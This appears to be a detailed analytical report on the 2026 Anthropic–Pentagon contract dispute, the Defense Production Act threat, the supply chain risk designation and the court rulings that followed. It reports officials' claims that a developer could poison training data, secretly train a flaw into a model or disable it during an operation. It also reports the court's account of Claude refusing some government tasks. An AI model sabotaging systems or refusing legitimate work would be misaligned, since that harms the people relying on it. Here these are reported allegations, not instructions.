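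None of the emails quoted by The Next Web or the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions the Defense Production Act. The court's evidence for the threat is a sworn statement by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, about the 24 February meeting. The quoted passages are a small part of the about 46 pages of emails in the court record, so the act may come up elsewhere in them. But the two sides were already stuck in January, well before anyone is known to have raised the act.

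### What each side offered

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum had made that the standard term for every AI contract, so Michael had little room to bargain.

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". Amodei restated the two limits instead. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles".

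Weapons were hard to compromise on. Anthropic was willing to let Claude help with missile defense, an exception that Gizmodo describes as covering "defensive weapons". But Michael told Amodei that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. His view had some merit, since a warship might shoot down an incoming missile and then use the same sensors and crew to fire at the ship that launched it. If the contract allowed Claude to help with only one of these, someone would have to tell them apart during a battle.

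This is probably also the source of Michael's most serious accusation, made in a memorandum of 2 March, that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said under oath that he meant the real-time calls for exceptions that he says Anthropic requested on 4 December.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, denies that the company ever asked for any approval role. Heck swore that Anthropic had even proposed a clause disclaiming any right "to control or veto" lawful military decisions. Michael responded on social media that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of four months of talks. He added that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for a missile attack that could kill millions of Americans.

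The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But the two accounts are closer than they sound, because if a contract forbids something and the supplier can grant exceptions, the customer has to ask before doing it. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible by offering to consider exceptions, while Michael heard that he would need a company's permission to stop a missile. "Approval role" does describe how exceptions for the two forbidden uses might have worked, but the term is misleading because Anthropic would have had no say over anything the contract already allowed.

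### Going public

Both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to public remarks by "senior administration officials".

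On 15 February a senior official told Axios that the Pentagon might end its relationship with Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) also reported that the Pentagon was demanding the same "all lawful purposes" terms from four leading AI companies. At 10:27 that night Amodei emailed Michael to clear up some misunderstandings. He began the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), by thanking Michael for his message and saying that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

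The next day the threat became more specific. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who said Hegseth was close to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The official admitted that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain" and promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

When Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, Anthropic had known for eight days that the Pentagon might shut it out. At the meeting, Hegseth added a deadline and a threat to use the Defense Production Act.

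### From the ultimatum to the deadline

The talks continued after the ultimatum. Anthropic told Axios after the meeting that it had "continued good-faith conversations" about its usage policy, and over the next two days the Pentagon sent new contract language. Amodei wrote to Michael on 26 February that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He also pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance.

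Amodei published his refusal the same day. He acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors and said that Anthropic would prefer to keep serving it. But he wrote that the threats "do not change our position" and that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. Anthropic said it was not leaving the negotiations. It objected that the new language had made "virtually no progress" on the two restrictions, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

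Michael replied by calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex". *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he also warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. On this view, even if Anthropic's limits were sensible, a company should not be the one to set them.

By Friday 27 February, refusing had become more attractive to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting the company, and that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had praised its "integrity and principle". Lawmakers from both parties had raised concerns about the Pentagon's approach.

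OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with Anthropic too, although the companies are fierce rivals. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) describes a CNBC interview in which he questioned the Pentagon's "threatening" move and said he mostly trusted Anthropic and believed it cared about safety. Altman also stated red lines for OpenAI that Gizmodo considered identical to Anthropic's.

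Talks reportedly continued that afternoon. The Pentagon had agreed to remove some wording that Anthropic disliked, but Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans. This might include their search histories, GPS locations and credit card purchases. Anthropic refused to allow this use.

### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and wrote of Claude, "We don't need it, we don't want it". But he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used the technology six months to phase it out.

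A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said no military contractor could do any business with it. He said Anthropic would keep providing its services for "no more than six months" to allow a smooth transition.

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act in his post, but both hinted that the government could compel Anthropic to provide its services. Trump warned that if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to force it to cooperate, and it would face serious civil and criminal penalties. Hegseth stated that Anthropic would continue its services but did not say what would oblige it to.

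If Anthropic had refused to help, Trump would have needed a law to punish it under, and the Defense Production Act would have been an obvious choice because it makes willful disobedience a crime. But that he had the act in mind is only a guess, and his warning might also have referred to the existing contracts or to nothing in particular.

The Pentagon could have ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the current Claude for six months, on the current terms, while it found a replacement. Such an order would have resembled those given to gas suppliers in the California energy crisis, and it would have been much easier to defend than one based on the ultimatum. Neither post changed Anthropic's contract terms for the phase-out, so the two restrictions would have stayed in place.

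Anthropic was willing to help, so the Pentagon did not need an order. Amodei had been offering a smooth transition for months, and after the designation he said that troops should not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The concern was real because the military was using Claude to plan and support operations in Iran, a defense official told The Washington Times (2026).

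Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about them "straight up lies". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic because the company favored regulating AI, had not supported Trump and had kept to its red lines.

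### "Very close"

Amodei and Michael went back to exchanging drafts within days of the posts, even though Hegseth had written that his decision was final. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

Michael wrote that he had taken the word "unlawful" out of the section on bulk data collection, which roughly restored Anthropic's wording from the night before. The only other change he required was to replace "only as permitted under" the law in Anthropic's draft with "in accordance with". He thought he had made significant concessions and said he was running out of time.

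The difference in wording could matter a great deal. Suppose the Pentagon buys location records for a million phones and asks Claude to work out where their owners worship and whom they meet. If no law addresses this, the Pentagon could say it was acting "in accordance with" the law because it was breaking none. "Only as permitted under" might require it to point to a law that allowed the analysis. Some lawyers would treat the two phrases as equivalent, and Michael may have considered the change a minor edit. But Amodei's whole objection on surveillance was that the law has gaps, and the wording could determine what the Pentagon was allowed to do in those gaps.

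The email also suggests that weapons were no longer an obstacle. If this was the only change the Pentagon required, Michael must have been satisfied with whatever the draft said about autonomous warfare.

Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter designating it a supply chain risk. The letter was dated 3 March, so Hegseth had approved the designation before Michael wrote that a deal was close. Amodei's memorandum to his staff also leaked on 4 March, shortly after Michael sent his email. The leak cannot have caused a designation dated the day before, but it may have made the deal harder to rescue. On 5 March, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) still reported that a settlement was possible. The two sides did not reach one, and the Pentagon canceled its agreement with Anthropic, which was worth up to $200 million.

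### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation for the collapse is that the Pentagon would accept no limits on its use of Claude beyond the law, while Anthropic insisted on two. Neither gave way on this between the fall and the end of February.

The Pentagon also had a reason not to make an exception. Michael said on a podcast that he wanted all of its AI suppliers on the same terms, so that it would have a backup if one failed (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). That makes sense, because if Claude and its replacement could do different things, a unit that switched models during an operation would have to change its plans too. Other companies might also have asked for whatever Anthropic got.

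Still, incompatible terms cannot fully explain the collapse. Altman said that OpenAI had the same red lines, and the Pentagon signed an agreement with it anyway. OpenAI may have been content to protect its red lines through technical safeguards and existing law, while Anthropic wanted a contractual right to refuse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in late March that OpenAI's exact wording was unlikely to satisfy Anthropic, which suggests that the two companies differed on more than tone. But by 4 March Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over a few words, a difference small enough that more patient negotiators might have resolved it.

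Distrust probably also mattered. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic had begun as a "potentially manageable" business problem. He thought the company became a security threat because it insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for an approval role, and used the talks for its own publicity. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a military use of Claude that its contract clearly allowed.

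That last complaint seems to refer to the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Michael said on the podcast that Pentagon leaders realized how much they depended on one company when Anthropic questioned Palantir after the raid. They feared they might lose access to Claude partway through an operation if Anthropic disapproved of it.

Much of the Pentagon officials' alarm at this was misplaced. Anthropic could not switch off a model that the Pentagon was already running, and Amodei had told officials before the designation that the company had no objection to how they used Claude in the operation. Their alarm was still understandable, because Claude was the only model on their classified systems and its maker had strong views about war. Anthropic could also have refused to supply newer models, and over a year or two that might have mattered almost as much as a shutdown.

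Michael's complaint about publicity is harder to accept, because if public hostility damaged the talks, both sides were responsible. Amodei campaigned in public during private talks, and his essay is unlikely to have helped Michael persuade Hegseth to accept a compromise. At the same time, Pentagon officials were briefing reporters anonymously, and one threatened to punish Anthropic.

The Next Web notes that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The stock is a legitimate reason to scrutinize his role, but no known email shows that it affected his decisions. Hegseth had also committed the Pentagon to its terms before the talks broke down.

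The Pentagon could walk away because other suppliers were available. xAI had agreed to let the military use its model on classified systems, OpenAI was about to do the same, and officials were talking to Google. Some contractors were also not worried about losing Claude. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on any single company's model.

The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Insiders told Axios that rival models were months behind it for warfare, and the six-month phase-out also suggests that no good substitute was ready. Having alternatives probably made officials more willing to risk a break with Anthropic without making them want one.

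### How much the ultimatum contributed

Metz (2026), in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, writes that the ultimatum "set off a chain of events" that led to the designation and to OpenAI's deal. This is a fair description of that week. Hegseth's deadline forced a decision by Friday. Without it, the two sides might have kept exchanging drafts. The deadline was his own choice, since his memorandum had allowed until early July to put the new language into contracts.

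The ultimatum also made it harder for Amodei to compromise. Before 24 February he could have accepted weaker wording and called it a sensible adjustment, but afterwards his employees and the people who had signed letters supporting him would have seen it as a surrender. Hegseth, similarly, could not extend a public deadline without looking weak.

The Pentagon was close to cutting ties on 16 February, before it set any deadline. The relationship might well have ended without the ultimatum, though later and more quietly. The ultimatum explains the timing and bitterness of the break better than it explains the disagreement itself.

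Any effect of the threat to use the act is even harder to find. In his statement, Amodei listed it with the other threats and said none of them had changed his position. By Thursday, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had stopped mentioning it. No published email shows either side making or withdrawing an offer because of it. People may have discussed it privately, and Anthropic's lawyers must have prepared for an order, but nothing on the record shows that it helped or hurt the negotiations.

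### Why the threat did not work as leverage

Rozenshtein had thought the threat might work without an order. The day after the ultimatum, he wrote that Hegseth did not need to win in court and "just needs the threat to be credible enough to change behavior". The legal uncertainty might even be the point, since Anthropic could not be sure of winning either. Joel Dodge told Grantham-Philips that the administration was counting on "a lot of forces" to make the company give in by Friday.

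To support his argument, Rozenshtein quoted James Baker, who wrote in a 2021 paper on the act that the availability of a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result "through consultation". But Baker was describing a quite different situation, the Biden administration's dealings with vaccine makers during the pandemic. Officials worked out with the companies what was needed, a style he called "friendly", and also used the priority power to get materials to vaccine factories. They left the much broader allocation power unused because the milder priority power was working.

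The vaccine makers already wanted to make vaccines. The government could help them get supplies, and the possibility of stronger orders gave everyone a further reason to cooperate. Anthropic, by contrast, objected to the result the Pentagon wanted. It believed that Claude was not safe for either prohibited use and that dropping its limits would defeat the company's founding purpose. A company in that position has much less reason to give in early, especially when it has a decent chance of stopping the order in court.

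The threat was also not very credible. Hegseth could not have issued an allocation order himself, since Commerce or the President would have had to act. He had also told Amodei that he had many other vendors, which was hard to reconcile with the possibility that he would declare Anthropic essential. And he was threatening to ban the same product he might seize, so the more seriously Anthropic took the ban, the less reason it had to expect an order.

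Dan Meyer, a national security lawyer, gave The Washington Times a different explanation. He thought officials were turning to both the supply chain label and the act because they could not ban a company without a reason, and he expected a legal challenge. This may explain the label, but an order under the act would not ban a company. It makes more sense as a way to keep Claude, which is consistent with an official's comment to Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now".

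Anthropic may have feared another outcome more than an order. Albergotti predicted on the night of the ultimatum that the Pentagon would use the act to force Anthropic to comply, which would give both sides part of what they wanted. The military would get Claude without the restrictions, and Anthropic could "save face" because it had no choice. Under an order, Anthropic would also have kept its largest military customer, received some protection from lawsuits, and been able to seek relief in court within days.

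Amodei would probably not have welcomed use of the Defense Production Act, since Claude might then have done the things he objected to. But the supply chain label threatened Anthropic's business with every company that worked for the military, and offered it nothing in return. If any threat brought him back to negotiations in March, it was more likely the label, which Hegseth had announced by then. The act was no longer part of the dispute.

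The threat may still have affected other AI companies. The employees who signed the open letter thought the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". But xAI and OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" in some of their contracts before the deadline, and Altman criticized the threat on the day he made his deal. He may have signed to avoid an ultimatum of his own or because he saw an opportunity, but his known statements from that day don't show which.

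## Essential supplier or security risk: the two threats in court

The threat to use the Defense Production Act seems to have had little effect on the talks, but six months later Judge Rita Lin cited it as evidence against the Pentagon. She had to consider, among other things, whether officials really feared that Anthropic might sabotage military systems. If they did, it was odd that Hegseth had talked of forcing the company to keep supplying the military only days before he labeled it a supply chain risk.

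### The charge of contradiction

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said the two threats contradict each other, because one labels Anthropic a security risk and the other labels Claude essential to national security. Lin made a similar point in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She wrote that applying the Defense Production Act would mean the company was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it".

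According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's lawyers also objected in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

The charge that the two threats contradict each other is a little too strong as a statement about the law, because the act has no procedure for declaring a company essential. The President can place a priority order for something as ordinary as boots without finding that it is essential. He needs that finding only to control a material's distribution in the civilian market. The contradiction comes mostly from Hegseth, who spoke of designating Anthropic as essential to national security, according to Sarah Heck's undisputed account.

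Amodei's wording also differs from Lin's, in which the same company is both essential and dangerous. Amodei said that the company was supposed to be dangerous and its product essential, which is easier to defend.

### Can the two threats be reconciled?

The Pentagon's simplest answer would be that Hegseth was offering alternatives. A landlord can threaten to evict a tenant or to hold him to his lease, though he cannot do both. Heck described the threats as alternatives, although some officials told reporters that Hegseth would carry out both.

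This explains how Hegseth could make both threats, but not what he believed when he made them. If he thought on 24 February that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models, it would have been reckless even to consider compelling the company to supply them.

He might have become afraid later, since Emil Michael wrote that the risk grew during the negotiations. But nearly everything Michael complained of had happened before 24 February, and the main new event after that was Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic had been insisting on its restrictions for months, the disputed conversation about real-time exceptions was in December, and the question about the Maduro raid followed the January operation.

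Another answer is that the government can value a technology and distrust its maker without contradiction. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if it builds them into sensitive systems, according to Fox News.

However, a buyer in that position usually wants the product without the maker's continued involvement. An order under the act would keep Anthropic involved, especially if it covered future models, which Anthropic would have to train. This answer works best for a version of Claude that the Pentagon had already tested and installed. Anthropic could not alter that version, so the Pentagon could have kept using it and refused anything newer. But Michael claimed that even an installed model was at risk.

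The best answer is that dependence can be a danger. Suppose a hospital gets a vital drug from a single manufacturer, and the manufacturer objects to one of the ways the hospital's doctors use it. The objection is dangerous because the drug is essential. The hospital might try to bind the manufacturer to a long contract or switch to another drug, and either would address the same worry. Similarly, the act might have bound Anthropic to the Pentagon, and the designation would end the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic. This reasoning fits Michael's account of officials' alarm after the Maduro raid.

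That removes most of the contradiction, but it creates a legal problem for the Pentagon. The supply chain label was meant for suppliers that might sabotage their products, not those that might stop selling them. How much the distinction mattered depended on which law the Pentagon was using.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic in two letters, each under a different law. Under both laws, he had to determine in writing that excluding the supplier was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. The main differences are these:

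| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
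| Notice to the supplier | No standard notice before exclusion | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to Lawfare, which notes that the statute's verbs describe covert, hostile acts. Judge Lin wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the government had never applied the security-risk designation to an American company.

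The 2018 law is broader. It covers "any person", and "otherwise manipulate" could mean something milder than "otherwise subvert". But both "otherwise" phrases end lists that begin with sabotage, so a judge could reasonably read them as covering only similar conduct.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 law. The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, and the posts by Trump and Hegseth, in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March. The older law limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its reasons, but Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this. In the end, the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

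Neither court had to follow the other. They could look at much the same facts and reach opposite results, and they did.

### Michael's memorandum

The Pentagon's reasons for the designation came almost entirely from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on Monday 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer attached the memorandum to their formal recommendation.

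Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that a developer with privileged access could poison the training data by adding corrupted examples that teach the model harmful behavior. He thought Anthropic could also disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of a military operation if the company felt its red lines had been crossed. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

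He also argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk.

In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's Claude before or during an operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, responded that the company cannot access a model once it is installed. Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later, and government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

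They said they were concerned that Anthropic might secretly train a flaw into its next model and that the Pentagon might not notice before installing it. This concern is reasonable, because testers can check how a model answers thousands of prompts, but it might still behave differently in a situation nobody thought to test.

But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on the claim that Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's trust by questioning the military's use of Claude, keeping its restrictions and criticizing officials in public. The government's lawyers also cited the prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

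When Lin asked in March what the designation would forbid, the government's lawyer agreed that a contractor with an ordinary license could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. This concession made the fear of sabotage look especially weak, because Claude Code would be an obvious way for Anthropic to plant malicious code in a military system if it wanted to. The concession is probably better evidence against that fear than Hegseth's threat to use the act, because the lawyer was describing the actual scope of the ban.

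### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending the measures before her while the case continued. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and hire another company. She asked whether the government could also ban Anthropic from every federal agency, forbid military contractors to do any business with it, and label it a potential saboteur.

Lin thought all of this was probably illegal, and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She found that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms was no reason to infer that it might turn to sabotage. The government's lawyer would not defend the ban on contractors, which he said had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he did not know.

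Her final ruling on 27 August went further, holding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. On the second point, she relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's ruling nine days earlier in favor of a company called Hesai. That court held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

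Lin also held that the designation violated section 3252. In her view, Congress was concerned with covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued about its contract openly. The Pentagon had also skipped several required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth was supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his letters did not mention any.

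Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and siding with several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none at all.

### How Lin used the threat to invoke the act

Lin mentions the act three times in her August order. It appears in the introduction, in her account of the meeting on 24 February, and in her discussion of the First Amendment, where it matters most to her legal reasoning.

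The judge had already found retaliation under the usual test. She then asked whether Anthropic would still win under the test, more lenient to the government, that courts use when the government acts as an employer or a customer. Under that test, a judge weighs the speaker's rights against the government's legitimate interests. The government said its interest was protecting military systems from sabotage.

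Lin answered that the government's conduct was "inconsistent with any genuine belief" that Anthropic was an adversary who might poison its software. Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the act shortly before the designation, and Michael had emailed Amodei about a nearly finished deal the day after it. In April the White House began discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos.

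The threat to use the act was therefore one of several pieces of evidence for a backup argument, and the judge could have reached the same result without it. It was also the weakest piece, because people bluff in negotiations, and if Hegseth never intended to use the act, his threat is little evidence of whether he trusted Anthropic. Michael's email is harder to explain, because he was trying to sign a contract with a company he had called hostile two days earlier. The reports about Mythos, if they are right, are even harder to explain, because an agency that fears sabotage by a company should not be installing that company's newest model.

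Lin did not consider whether the Pentagon's dependence on Claude could reconcile the two threats, and her order does not record the government making that argument. The argument might not have helped much in her court, because Section 3252 requires a risk from an adversary, and a fear of depending on Anthropic does not make the company an adversary.

She did not decide whether an order under the act would have been lawful, because Hegseth never issued one. She said several times that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but that does not settle whether a supplier may refuse the Pentagon.

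### Was it retaliation?

Lin's finding of retaliation is well supported, but the timing is among her weaker evidence. She gave weight to the government acting the day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth had set the deadline for that day, and threatened much the same measures, two days before the statement.

Lin also pointed to a court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have saved itself by accepting the Pentagon's terms. That is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, which offered Anthropic that option.

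Michael's memorandum is much stronger evidence, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The posts by Trump and Hegseth also attacked Anthropic's politics and rhetoric at length, which they would not have needed to do if they were worried only about the security of its software.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, criticized the ruling. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, agreed with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought she had overlooked what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier that its missions depend on. In his view, a company can refuse the government's business, but it cannot become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

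This is the argument from dependence again. It is a reasonable case for replacing Anthropic but a weaker objection to Lin's ruling, because she left the Pentagon free to replace the company and Amodei had offered to help. The government had a better point about subcontractors, which was that its ordinary purchasing powers could not keep Claude out of products it bought from other companies. Lin replied that Michael had not given this as a reason for the designation, and that the ordinary rules also seemed to have ways of dealing with subcontractors.

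### The D.C. Circuit

The designation under the 2018 law remained in force throughout. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

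At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed worried about the technology itself. Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

The judges split the same way on 25 September. Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute about whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would "perform as needed and intended".

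Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. On free speech, he held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Katsas's opening summary of these reasons does not mention the Defense Production Act, and the contradiction would matter much less under his approach. Lin asked whether the Pentagon honestly saw Anthropic as a saboteur, and someone who fears a saboteur does not normally try to become its customer. Katsas asked whether Claude might fail to do what the military needed. An official can worry about that and still think Claude is the best model available, and might even want to compel Anthropic to remove the restrictions for that reason.

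So the argument from dependence fits the majority's reading of section 4713 quite well, though it would have been of little use under section 3252. Henderson thought that reading was wrong. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She said the law's history was about hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

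Henderson seems to have the better reading. A model that refuses a task because its developer openly trained it to is a poor fit for a list that starts with sabotage. If every unwelcome limitation counted as manipulation, the Pentagon could treat almost any software company as a supply chain risk. However, the wording "any person" supports the majority, and judges often defer to the military's predictions about security.

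The majority's summary also moves quickly between the refusals that Anthropic trained into Claude and the restrictions in the company's contract, which are easier to judge separately. The two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed were in the contract, and the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Still, the trained refusals give the Pentagon a reason to care about a developer's views, since the developer decides what to train into its next model.

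The two courts also described the overseas operation differently. Katsas described a dispute over what the contract allowed. Lin found only a question from one Anthropic executive, followed by Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection. If Lin's account is complete, the Pentagon had less reason for uncertainty by March than the majority suggested.

### The request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit's decision did not overturn Lin's, because it concerned a different designation and appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency suspension, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

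On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also said the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier decisions, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

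The court had not acted on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but a divided decision that conflicts with another court's is a good candidate for a rehearing.

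### The Pentagon moves off Claude

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, a little after the deadline.

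This weakens the idea that Claude was indispensable, although half a year is a long time to go without a replacement during a war. It also suggests that the Pentagon's dependence on Claude was a real problem, but one it could solve by ordinary means. Officials could have ordered the same transition in March without calling Anthropic a security risk.

In June, Trump also addressed the fear of interference more directly with a memorandum that barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military relies on unless the government approves first. The rule applies to every AI company, whatever its politics, and is much closer to the "less intrusive measures" that Hegseth had said were unavailable.

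Even if the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon will not have to resume using Claude. A win would remove the security-risk label and let other military contractors use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which is probably worth more to the company than its canceled agreement.

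## When the act expires and how Congress may narrow it

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with the act in February 2026 only because Congress had revived it a little over three months earlier. Congress has never made the act's main powers permanent, and they are due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

### The sunset clause

Section 717 of the act ends most of it on a fixed date, which Congress keeps moving. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Renewals used to last for years, but the last three have been short:

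| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Defense authorization law, August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defense authorization law, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Congress missed the first of these deadlines, so most of the act lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about usage terms that fall, and an ultimatum based on the act would have had no legal force during the lapse.

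The latest extension is a single sentence in a long funding bill. The sentence, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, changes only the act's expiry date. Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The bill funds the government until 11 December too, so Congress needs another funding bill by then to avoid a shutdown, and could easily add another extension to it.

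Congress could also use the annual defense bill, as it did in 2018 and 2025. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). But *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (Picon, 2026) reported that the bill faced trouble in the Senate, where Democrats were protesting the Iran war. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft. As of 5 December, no extension past 11 December is known to have passed.

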